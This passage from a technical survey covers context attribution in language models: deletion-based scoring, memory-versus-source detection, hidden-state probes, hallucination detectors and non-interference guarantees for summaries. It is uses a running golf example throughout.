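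SelfCite raised a model's average citation score on long documents from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences support each statement, so the gain is evidence that the citations give better support, but not that the model used the cited sentences to write the statements.

Comparing a sentence's probability with and without the source can also help check whether the source supports it. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, flagged sentences whose probability hardly changed when the source was removed. On RAGTruth, the AUROC for finding unsupported sentences was between 0.717 and 0.745, depending on the scoring model. A checker that read the full source and a prompted language model were both more accurate, but the comparison needed about a forty-seventh of the prompted model's computation. None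 of the scoring models had written the text they scored, so the results concern support and can't show what the original writer remembered.

### What a high score certifies

A high score means that the passage affected how likely this model was to produce this summary. Entailment checkers and citations cannot establish that causal link.

A source sentence can influence a summary without supporting it. If a summary wrongly claims that Villegas tied the record with his two holes-in-one, the sentence about the record may well score highly because the model misread it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a reader can go straight to the misread sentence. They also found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences than when it had the whole source.

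Influence also does not imply that the passage supplied the fact. A passage that mentions Nicklaus and Augusta but no dates may still make "1986" more probable by triggering what the model learned about his career in training. Deletion can also mislead because it shortens the source and can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

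A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. Suppose a summary gives the years of the first and sixth jackets and adds that they were 23 years apart. Deleting the source passage may barely affect "23" because both years are already in the summary, even though the number came indirectly from the source. Repetition and memory are more common reasons for a misleadingly low score.

### Two passages with the same date

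Suppose the permitted sources are two news articles, J and K, which both date the sixth jacket to 1986. The table gives made-up probabilities that the model writes "1986" where the summary states the year.

| | Both articles | J deleted | K deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the date | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| The model learned the date in training | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

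In the first row, deleting both articles gives a score of 3.87, so the model was very unlikely to write the year without them. Leave-one-out would make both articles seem unimportant, because deleting only J gives $\log(0.96/0.95) = 0.01$ and deleting only K gives 0.02.

ContextCite does better here because about a quarter of its random deletions remove both articles. A linear fit to the first row, before the penalty shrinks the weights, gives each article a weight of about 3.5, roughly half what either would get if it were the only source of the date. The problem returns when more articles repeat the date. If five articles gave it, any one of them would matter only when the other four were missing, which happens in one random deletion out of 16. There is also about a 36% chance that none of 32 random deletions would remove all five, in which case the fit would find almost no effect. Cohen-Wang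 and colleagues acknowledge that repeated information may break the assumption of linearity, and suggest testing the fitted model on deletions that weren't used to fit it.

Another way to share the credit is the *Shapley value*, which averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. Each of the five articles would come first in a fifth of the orders, so each would get a fifth of the credit. Exact Shapley values need far more runs than leave-one-out. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out faster than Shapley scoring but less robust when a source contains duplicated supporting sentences.

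Long documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions about long PDFs in which a benchmark had marked the location of the answer. For about one question in five, another part of the document stated a required fact just as fully. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, since the same number often appears in several statements and again in a summary.

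They then hid the marked location from four models that had answered correctly. When the document contained another copy of the fact, 76% to 94% of the answers survived. When every known copy was hidden too, only 20% to 53% survived. Each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions, but the difference was at least 40 percentage points for all four. A tester who hid only the marked location would often have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on the document.

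Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that are often confused in deletion tests. Removing one copy of a fact shows whether that copy was necessary, while removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. Neither test shows which copy the model read, and deletion may not be able to show this for a summary of several articles. A program that searched for copies automatically recovered 78% of the extra effect of hiding them all, so a tester doesn't need to find every copy by hand.

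### A date the model already knows

In the second row of the table, the model has stored the date. J and K each score 0.01, almost the same as in the first row. A tester who looks only at those scores can't tell whether the model needed one of the two copies of the date or neither.

Deleting both articles separates the two cases, with a score of 3.87 in the first and 0.07 in the second. Removing the whole source therefore solves the problem of repetition. But the low score in the second case shows only that the model *could* have written 1986 without the articles, and it may still have taken the year from one of them.

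*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this effect by scoring passages about cybersecurity before and after training three models on some of the material. After training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third method based on output probabilities shifted downward. Scores from a fourth method, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly. The ranking of the passages also changed considerably under all four methods.

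The experiment then adapted each method to label passages as ones the model had trained on or ones it saw only in the prompt. Half the passages were of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best method was right 52% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it appears, because the labels record what was in the training data, not what the model relied on. A model can rely on the prompt for a passage it also trained on, so a method that perfectly detected which source the model used might still have scored badly.

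### Ten methods on claims of known origin

Abbas and colleagues had better labels to test against, because they had already edited the sources and seen which claims each model kept when the passages said otherwise. They scored the claims with ten methods and measured how well each method separated remembered claims from the rest. They wrote their own versions of the methods, except in a separate test of ContextCite. The table averages the results over six models.

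| What the method compares | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predictions with and without the source, at the disputed word | 0.79 |
| Predictions with and without the source, over the sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| SelfCite's test of whether the cited passage is sufficient | 0.67 |
| Predictions with single passages deleted | 0.61 |
| SelfCite's test of whether the cited passage is necessary | 0.59 |

Two quite different calculations tied for first place. One measured how much the source changed the model's uncertainty at the disputed word, and the other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both were computed at the disputed word, with the whole source removed. Averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal because only one of its roughly dozen tokens carries the disputed date.

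ContextCite performed worst of the deletion methods in the tests that included it. On Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per claim, its AUROC was 0.507, and the margin of error included chance (0.5). On the same claims, leave-one-out scored 0.541 and the contrast at the disputed word scored 0.78. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage removes support from every possible answer, whereas an edit makes the model choose between two. When other passages or the model's memory can still supply the date, the date's probability barely falls, wherever the model got it.

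The average of 0.79 overstates how well the best method works. It includes 0.88 for the smallest model, which had only six remembered claims. For Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had the most, the figures were 0.74 and 0.70. The method was also given the word to examine. When it had to check every number in an answer by Qwen2.5-7B and use the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

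### Knowing a fact and using it

Almost all the useful information came from the run without the source. With the passages in the prompt, the model's confidence in a date did not indicate where the date had come from, and the AUROC was close to 0.5 for five of the six models. Confidence in a date such as 1986 is high whether the model read it in the passages or learned it in training, but when the passages are removed, confidence stays high only if the model learned the date in training.

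This is also the method's weakness, because it measures whether the model could produce the date without the passages, not whether it relied on memory when it had them. Of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of those it couldn't. The signal works because of this more than fourfold difference, but the model usually followed the passages even when it could have produced the claim without them.

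The AUROC was only 0.651 for claims the model already knew, compared with 0.812 for claims it didn't. The signal is therefore weakest where a user most needs it, because a model can hardly add a fact from memory that it never learned. Abbas and colleagues regard distinguishing what a model knows from what it used as the main unsolved problem. They tested only output probabilities and leave open whether a model's internal activity carries more information.

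### When is a flag worth raising?

A detector can be better than chance and still not be worth acting on. Suppose a system marks some claims as "possibly from memory". Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, and let a missed claim cost $c$ units. If the system flags a share $b$ of all claims with precision $p$, each correct flag saves $c$ and each wrong one costs 1. The net gain per claim is

$$b\,[\,pc - (1 - p)\,] = b\,[\,p(1 + c) - 1\,]$$

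This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

When the two mistakes are equally serious, $c = 1$ and precision must exceed 0.5. The best precision Abbas and colleagues achieved at any number of flags was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 100 flags would catch 45 remembered claims and cast doubt on 55 sound ones, for a net loss of 10 units. Even this result was due less to the detector than to Qwen2.5-14B's high rate of remembered claims, which gave the detector more to find.

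Treating a missed claim and a false alarm as equally harmful is a harsh assumption, though, because a missed claim misleads the reader about where a fact came from, while a false alarm only prompts an unnecessary look at the source. At a precision of 0.45, flagging is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.22 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is three times as harmful, the required precision falls to 0.25, and the same 100 flags bring a net benefit of 80 units.

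Abbas and colleagues calculated that, at that ratio, flagging would reduce the combined penalty for misses and false alarms by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3% for Llama and nothing for the other three models. The largest reduction they found was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B when a miss counted five times as much as a false alarm, and it required flagging 35% of the claims. The reductions would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the system wouldn't know in advance which word to examine.

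The right value of $c$ depends on the reader. If a reader needs only one accurate summary and has already checked every claim in it, $c$ is zero and no detector of this kind is worth running.

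## Can a model's internal activity show whether it used memory?

Abbas and colleagues looked for signs of memory in a model's output probabilities, which are the final result of a long calculation. A model could assign the same 96% probability to "1986" whether it copied the year from the golf passage or recalled it. The earlier steps of the calculation may differ between the two cases, and anyone who has the model's weights can record those steps.

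### Hidden states and probes

A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and updates it in a series of *layers* (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). In each layer, attention heads bring in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Attention heads can therefore carry "1986" from the passage, while feed-forward modules, where researchers think models store many facts, can supply it from training.

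A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To train a probe for origin, a researcher collects hidden states from answers whose origin is known and labels them 1 for memory and 0 for the source. A program then adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the language model, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that weren't used in training.

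A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so its score is only as informative as the labels on those examples. If every "memory" example were about golf and every "source" example about tennis, the probe could score perfectly by recognizing the sport, without detecting whether the model used memory.

### Making examples with a known origin

Early origin probes, which predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, got their labels from cases where the two disagree. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives a model a false statement and then asks it to complete the same sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" is labeled as coming from the prompt and "France" as coming from memory. Any other answer gets no label.

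In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that such a probe may learn how a model handles contradictions instead of where an answer came from. They built their own collection, AttriWiki, from examples in which only one source could supply the answer. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, chose up to three names in each, and used a direct question, a short dialogue and an unfinished passage to test whether the model could produce each name without seeing it.

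If the model passed any of these tests, the team deleted every mention of the name from the passage, which left memory as the only way to answer. If it failed all three, they left the name in the passage, so the model had to read it there. They deleted a different name from these passages so that the probe couldn't learn to recognize passages with something missing. GPT-4o-mini did the editing and ended each passage with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

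The team made between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the probes by *macro-F1*. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 is its average over the two labels. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

A linear probe that read only the last layer, at the first token of the answer, scored about 0.84. It scored 0.91 to 0.92 when it used a learned blend of all the layers, with most of the weight on the middle and upper-middle ones. A small neural network that read the blend at the last token of the name scored highest, at 0.96.

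Without retraining, the linear probe was also at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions: SQuAD, where the answer is in a paragraph given to the model, and WebQuestions, where the model gets no paragraph and has to answer from memory. This is weak evidence by itself, because a probe could score perfectly on both sets by detecting whether there was a paragraph. Brink and colleagues therefore tested several such shortcuts.

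| Test | Result | Shortcut it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that saw only the text of the AttriWiki passages | Macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.67 | The wording gives away the label |
| A fact the model knew, with an unrelated paragraph | 92% labelled as memory | Any paragraph means "source" |
| An unrelated paragraph that contained the answer's words | Accuracy of 0.724 | Matching words mean "source" |
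| A statement that contradicted what the model knew | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 | The probe works only when nothing conflicts |

The text-only classifiers did better than guessing, so some of the labels can be predicted from the wording alone, but not enough to explain the probes' scores. The results with unrelated paragraphs nearly rule out the idea that the probe only detects whether there is a paragraph.

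Matching words are a more serious problem. In this test, the linear probe on Llama scored 0.724, down from 0.919 on AttriWiki. The small neural network, which had done slightly better on AttriWiki, fell to 0.541, close to guessing, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the answer's words were in the prompt. Brink and colleagues didn't verify that every paragraph in the test was irrelevant, so a few of the verdicts counted as errors may be correct.

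On the contradictory statements, the AttriWiki probe beat the older method's own probe on all three models, by 3 to 13 percentage points. But its scores varied widely by subject. For Mistral, it scored 0.837 on geography but only 0.369 on company facts (such as who makes a product), which were almost absent from the probe's training data.

### When both sources contain the fact

In most summaries, the model reads facts that it may also remember. When Brink and colleagues gave models paragraphs containing the answers to questions the models could already answer, the probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as coming from the paragraph. They conclude that the probe doesn't simply detect stored facts, because if it did, it would have labelled most of these answers as coming from memory.

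That conclusion seems right, but nobody knows whether the 87.1% is correct, and the true figure could be 50% or 99%. In AttriWiki, the team knew where each answer came from because they had removed the other source. When both sources are available, the answer is the same whichever one the model used, so there is no independent label to check the probe's classification against.

The AttriWiki labels also match almost perfectly with whether the name appears in the passage. It appears in every "source" example, and the team had deleted it from every "memory" example. A program that searched the passage for the model's answer would score close to 1.0 without examining the model. The same program would work on the contradictory statements, because "Italy" is in the prompt and "France" isn't. A probe is useful only where this search fails, which is when the passage contains a fact that the model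 may have remembered anyway. Of the labeled tests, only the one with unrelated paragraphs containing the answer resembles that case, and there the linear probe was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the probe detects whether a model used a paragraph, not just whether the answer was available in it. Brink and colleagues gave models questions they could answer from memory, each with an unrelated paragraph. When the probe indicated that a model had relied on the paragraph, the answer was up to 70% more likely to be wrong. Because all the paragraphs were unrelated to the questions, availability can't explain the difference. However, the probe may have been detecting a general sign of confusion that accompanies wrong answers.

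A probe with two labels also has no way to report that both sources contributed. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, address this by measuring the two contributions separately. Earlier work had used one direction in the space of hidden states, with the prompt at one end and memory at the other. On such a scale, strong contributions from both can cancel out and look the same as none from either. Islam and colleagues instead learn two directions at right angles, $u_c$ for the context (the prompt) and $u_p$ for parametric knowledge (memory), and calculate memory's share at each token as

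$$\alpha^p = \frac{|u_p \cdot h|}{|u_c \cdot h| + |u_p \cdot h|}$$

They found the directions by running each model with an instruction to follow only the prompt, with an instruction to follow only its memory, and with neither instruction. They then swapped parts of the hidden states between runs and kept the directions along which a swap produced the intended answer.

When the prompt and the model's memory agreed, the hidden states were closer to the memory direction. The AttriWiki probe mostly attributed such cases to the prompt instead. The two studies used different questions and read different tokens, and Islam and colleagues used versions of the models trained to follow instructions, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show how much the answer can depend on the method when there is no label to check it against. The swapping procedure can't supply that label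 either, because swapping one source for the other changes nothing visible when both give the same answer.

Islam and colleagues also found that explanations containing hallucinations aligned strongly with the memory direction, while faithful ones were more balanced. Strong alignment with the memory direction may therefore be a warning sign of unsupported text, which is easier to test for because people can label it.

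### Detecting unsupported text from the inside

Sun and colleagues found that attention heads can lose information from the source and that feed-forward modules can overwrite it. Their detector, *ReDeEP* (2024), has a score for each fault. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines both scores clearly and applies them to six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

The *external context score* measures how closely a new token resembles the parts of the source that received the most attention. If $e$ is the average representation of those parts and $x$ is the token's hidden state in the last layer, the score is

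$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

The *parametric knowledge score*, $P$, measures how much a feed-forward module changes the model's prediction. The program converts the hidden states just before and just after the module into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped at each point. $P$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. ARC-JSD also uses this divergence.

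*ReDeEP* adds up each score over selected heads and layers and combines the totals as $\alpha P - \beta E$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The result is high when feed-forward modules change the prediction a lot and the text bears little resemblance to the source.

Despite their names, the scores don't directly measure where the text came from. A feed-forward module may change a prediction by correcting grammar as well as by supplying a fact. If the passage gives the year 1986 and the model also remembers it, a year produced from memory may still closely match the passage. The human labels used to test the detector also record whether the source supports the text, not where the text came from.

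Ding and colleagues tested *ReDeEP* on VeriGray, their collection of labelled summary sentences. *ReDeEP* had a balanced accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5 as a judge. It caught two thirds of the unfaithful sentences, but only 20% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful, compared with about 17% if it had flagged sentences at random. Two versions of LLM-Check, another detector based on internal activity, had lower balanced accuracies of 53.6% and 54.7%.

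This test put *ReDeEP* at a disadvantage. The detector read the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, while that model processed summaries that other models had written. It had no access to the internal activity of GPT-5 or Claude when they wrote the summaries. The 57.1% is therefore a fair measure of *ReDeEP* as a general-purpose checker, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would work on the model that wrote the summary.

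### Sparse features

A single number in a hidden state often helps represent several unrelated ideas, which makes hidden states hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. It learns by reconstructing the original hidden state from the features. Because so few features are active at once, each one tends to correspond to something recognizable.

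*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector built from such features. For each response, RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches on any token. It uses human-labelled responses to select the features that are most informative about whether a response contains a hallucination. It then learns a curve for each selected feature that converts the feature's value into a higher or lower risk, and adds up the results.

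One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responded to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gave no age. Another responded to words well supported by the source, and its activity lowered the estimated risk. Because each feature responds to particular words, RAGLens can point a reader to the suspicious part of a response, which an overall score can't do.

Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with *ReDeEP* on two collections of responses. Here both detectors could examine the model that had written the text.

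| Collection and model | RAGLens AUROC | *ReDeEP* AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.824 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.842 |

RAGLens was better in all four comparisons, though only slightly in the last. Both Llama-2 models are from 2023 and hallucinate far more than current ones. The team also built detectors on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that larger models generally made better detectors. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this trend continues in the much larger models people now use for summaries.

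A Llama-2-7B detector trained on other labelled summaries had an AUROC of 0.819 on the summaries in RAGTruth. On the same summaries, it scored 0.708 when trained on question answering and only 0.539 when trained on descriptions of data. Variety in the training examples also helped, as a detector trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries by various models, while one trained on AggreFact scored 0.533 on RAGTruth. Someone checking contract summaries this way would need labelled contract summaries for training, or at least a varied mixture of labelled text.

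These figures all measure how well a detector finds unsupported text. RAGLens can flag Nicklaus's birthplace because the passage doesn't mention it, but its training labels don't distinguish true additions from invented ones. If the model takes the year of the sixth jacket from memory and the passage also gives that year, RAGLens is correct not to flag it.

### How one model decides to cite

Probes and feature detectors find patterns that accompany a behavior but may have no effect on what the model does. *Activation patching* tests for an effect by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss used it to study citations.

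Researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document in the prompt, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They told the model to add a citation only if it used the document. After the answer "Kampala", the next token could be an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. They measured the model's tendency to cite by the difference between its scores for these two tokens.

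Patching copies one piece of internal activity, such as the output of a single attention head, from one run into the other. If $d$ is the difference between the two token scores, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activity from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises $d$ from −4 to 0, that component restores half the tendency to cite.

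The hidden state at the word "Uganda" in the question was especially important, and patching it was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The word is the same in both runs, but its hidden state differs because the model has already processed a document that either mentions Uganda or doesn't. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites depends partly on whether names in the document and the question match. The hidden state at the answer was not among the strongest influences, although it should have been if the citation depended on how the model had found the answer.

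Many components contribute to the model's decision to cite. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could create most of it. Amplifying the output of the important components by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on its answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. A person could make this model cite more often without making it rely more on the document.

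The study tested one 8-billion-parameter model, mostly on prompts with a single document. It didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it can't show that a particular answer came from memory. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so it's hard to tell whether the model recognized a relevant fact or only matched a name. A document saying that Uganda exports coffee would be a harder test. If the model cited that document as its source for Uganda's capital, that would be much stronger evidence that it was only matching names.

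### Why the probes and the probabilities disagree

The AttriWiki probes distinguished output based on memory from output based on the source, with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. However, Abbas and colleagues tested a Llama and a Qwen model of similar kind and size, and found that output probabilities calculated with the source in the prompt showed almost no sign of where the output came from. They concluded that a detector that reads "the model's state at generation time" measures the wrong quantity.

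That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. For each disputed word, they measured two numbers: its probability and the model's overall uncertainty at that point. Both are computed from a hidden state containing thousands of numbers, and many different hidden states can produce the same two, so the hidden state may carry more information. The AttriWiki results fit this explanation, since the probes did best when they had access to the middle layers. But even the probes limited to the last layer scored about 0.84, so at least some of the information remains just before the output.

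The other explanation is that the two studies' tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In AttriWiki, the answer is in the passage for one label and missing for the other. Abbas and colleagues tested claims for which the passages always supplied a value, and labeled them by which value the model gave after an edit. If the AttriWiki probes mainly detect whether the answer is in the passage, both results are correct, and the probes would do no better than the probabilities on the harder task.

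An experiment could decide between the explanations by combining the two methods:

1. Give a model the original passages and record its hidden states as it writes each claim, while its memory and the passages agree.
2. Edit the fact in the passages, run the model again, and label each claim by whether the model keeps the old value or adopts the new one.
3. Keep only the claims that the model can also produce without any passages, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting stored facts.
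4. Train a probe on the hidden states from the first step, and test it on claims about different subjects.

Comparing probabilities with and without the source gave an AUROC of 0.651 on claims that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. If a probe scored well above that and also beat a text-only classifier, hidden states would contain information about origin that the probabilities lack. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the AttriWiki probes had learned to detect availability. A researcher should also run the existing AttriWiki probe on the same claims, since a newly trained probe could succeed where the existing one fails.

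The experiment would have to be large. Of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce unaided, only 29 came from memory after the edit. With so few, an AUROC would have a margin of error of about ±0.11. Several hundred remembered claims would be enough for a clear result, but collecting them at the same rate would mean asking roughly ten thousand questions.

Even if the probe clearly succeeded, some doubt would remain, because the labels come from the edited run and the hidden states from the original one, and the model may use different sources in the two runs. If it does, the probe is predicting how the model responds to a contradiction, which is useful to know but not quite the same as where the original answer came from.

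### Using a probe on a summary

Suppose someone runs an AttriWiki probe while Llama-3.1-8B summarizes the golf passage, and the probe labels "Camilo Villegas" as coming from the source. The label means that the hidden state resembles those from training examples in which the model had to read a name in the passage. That resemblance is good evidence that the model read Villegas's name only if it has the same cause in the summary as in training. The probe has no tested error rate for cases like this one, where the passage contains the name and the model may also know about the person.

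The probe suits some claims better than others. The team trained it on short completions ending in a name and left out quantities and exact dates. Brink and colleagues report that it performs poorly on ordinary text that has no clear name to examine.

Each model also needs its own probe, because hidden states in Llama and Qwen, for example, have different meanings. An update to the model may require new training examples as well as a new probe. This is inexpensive for a small model. Adding Qwen2.5-7B to AttriWiki cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and took up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. Running the finished probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

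Access is a bigger obstacle. A customer using a closed model receives its text but not its hidden states, so only the developer can run a probe on the model that wrote the summary. The customer could run the finished summary through an open model and examine that model's hidden states, as Xiong and colleagues did with summaries written by other models. This would be another way to check whether the sources support the summary, but it wouldn't show what the original model drew from memory.

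## Can a system guarantee that outside knowledge stays out?

Probes and entailment checkers both make mistakes, so neither can prove that a summary contains nothing from the model's memory. A law firm that wants summaries based only on its contracts might prefer a system that guarantees this. Computer security has a strict standard called *non-interference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one domain doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second sees.

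Suppose a program reads a public file and a secret file, then prints a report. The program meets the standard only if replacing the secret file with any other would leave the report unchanged. It can fail even if the report never mentions the secret, for example if the secret affects the order of the paragraphs.

### Why a trained model can't fully comply

For a summarizer, the forbidden input is its training data. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted the standard to this case. They divide the training data $D$ into domains and let $a$ be the set of domains that a user may draw on. $M_D$ is the model trained on $D$, and $D'$ is any other training data that matches $D$ on the domains in $a$. For every request $x$, non-interference requires

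$$M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x)$$

Each side gives the probability of every possible output, so the forbidden data must not make any output even slightly more likely.

If a user permits only the documents in the prompt, $a$ is empty. The model would then have to write the same summary whether it was trained on the web or on random characters. A model trained on random characters can't write English. No useful model can meet this standard, because it learns language from the same training that teaches it facts about golf.

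The software around a model can offer a stronger guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language for AI agents in which inputs carry labels, such as "untrusted", and a result can depend only on inputs with its own label or a lower one. A system like this could keep an unapproved web page from influencing a summary. But the labels apply only to what enters the program, so they don't cover what the model learned in training.

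*Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013), a survey, calls the standard extremely restrictive even for ordinary software and describes weaker versions that let specified information through. A sensible version for summaries would allow knowledge of language but exclude particular facts.

### Training with and without a fact

Take the fact that Nicklaus was born in Columbus. A developer could train one model on the full data $D$ and another on $D_{-f}$, which is the same except that nothing in it reveals the birthplace. The fact doesn't interfere if, for the same sources $C$ and request $Q$, every possible summary $S$ is equally likely from both models:

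$$p_D(S \mid C, Q) = p_{D_{-f}}(S \mid C, Q)$$

If the first model mentions Columbus in 30 of 1,000 summaries of the golf passage and the second never does, the stored fact very probably caused those mentions. Worledge and colleagues use this comparison to define a training document's contribution. In the case of the sixth jacket, if a model that never saw the date in training writes "1986" just as often as the first model, the stored date doesn't affect the summary, even if the first model sometimes recalls it.

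Requiring exact equality is impractical. Even two models trained on the same data differ if they start from different random weights, so a tester would need several models trained with the fact and several trained without it to see whether removing it makes a difference beyond this random variation. Finding every trace of a famous fact is also hard, because a page might describe Nicklaus as coming from the capital of Ohio without naming Columbus.

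The main obstacle is the cost of training. Tiwari and colleagues point out that having a separate model for every combination of $m$ domains could require training $2^m$ models, which is over a million for 20 domains. A cheaper design would train two models and choose 1,000 facts, removing a random half from the first model's data and the other half from the second's. Each fact would then be missing from exactly one model, so comparing the models' summaries could show how often, on average, learning a fact causes a model to add it. The comparison couldn't establish whether this happened for any particular fact, and only a developer could afford the two training runs for a large model.

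Tiwari and colleagues avoid retraining by giving each domain its own small module, called an expert, and activating only the experts that a user is allowed to use. The choice among those experts must not depend on forbidden data either. The system meets the strict standard for the excluded domains and takes at most 1.9% longer to run. However, the experts extend existing language models, GPT-2 and OPT, and the guarantee doesn't cover what those models had already learned from public text. This design could therefore keep one client's files out of another client's summaries, but it couldn't keep out a public fact such as Nicklaus's birthplace.

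*Differential privacy* offers a weaker guarantee. It ensures that any one training example can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The exponent grows with the number of examples that must be protected together. At $\varepsilon = 8$, which Tiwari and colleagues call moderate, the factor is about 3,000 for a single document. For a fact that appears in 100 documents, it is $e^{800}$, which is too large to be a useful limit.

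### Exact quotation

A much cheaper design lets the summary contain only text copied from the source. A program searches the source for each quotation and rejects any it can't find. The program can also prevent misquotation while the model writes, by setting a token's score to minus infinity whenever that token would create a word sequence missing from the source.

The system guarantees that every quoted string of words occurs in the source. This holds without error, whether or not future documents resemble past ones. If a passage about golf doesn't contain the word "Columbus", the summary can't contain it either.

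Copied sentences can still mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. Human reviewers found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| It is unclear what such a word refers to | 15.4% |
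| Two pieces of text appear to be connected but aren't | 1.1% |
| A connecting word such as "but" has lost its context | 10.7% |
| The summary misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their rubbish behind, and that this is why an Indian army team planned a clean-up. A summary left out the sentence about rubbish, which implied that the team was going because most climbers fail. Another summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although those climbers had died trying to climb the mountain.

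Only the first and third problems in the table make a summary say something that the source doesn't support, and together they affected at most 5% of summaries. These systems are old, but a current model that copies sentences could make the same mistakes, because the errors come from how the copied pieces read together. For example, a summary of the golf passage could quote the words about Villegas's two holes-in-one, followed by the words about equalling the record, and repeat the false claim that he tied it.

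Quotation doesn't achieve non-interference either, because the model's stored knowledge, such as hindsight about a financial crisis, can still influence which sentences it quotes. If the model may also write sentences to link the quotations, the guarantee doesn't cover the linking sentences.

### Selecting before writing

A summary made only of quotations is often awkward to read. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, use quotation as a first step instead. A model copies out the relevant pieces of the source, and a program discards any that it can't find there. The model then sorts the pieces into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences in order:

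$$s_{i+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_1, \dots, s_i, C_{i+1})$$

Here $C_{i+1}$ is the group of pieces for the next sentence, and these pieces also serve as its citation. The input to each sentence is much narrower than the whole source, but $p$ still contains the stored knowledge.

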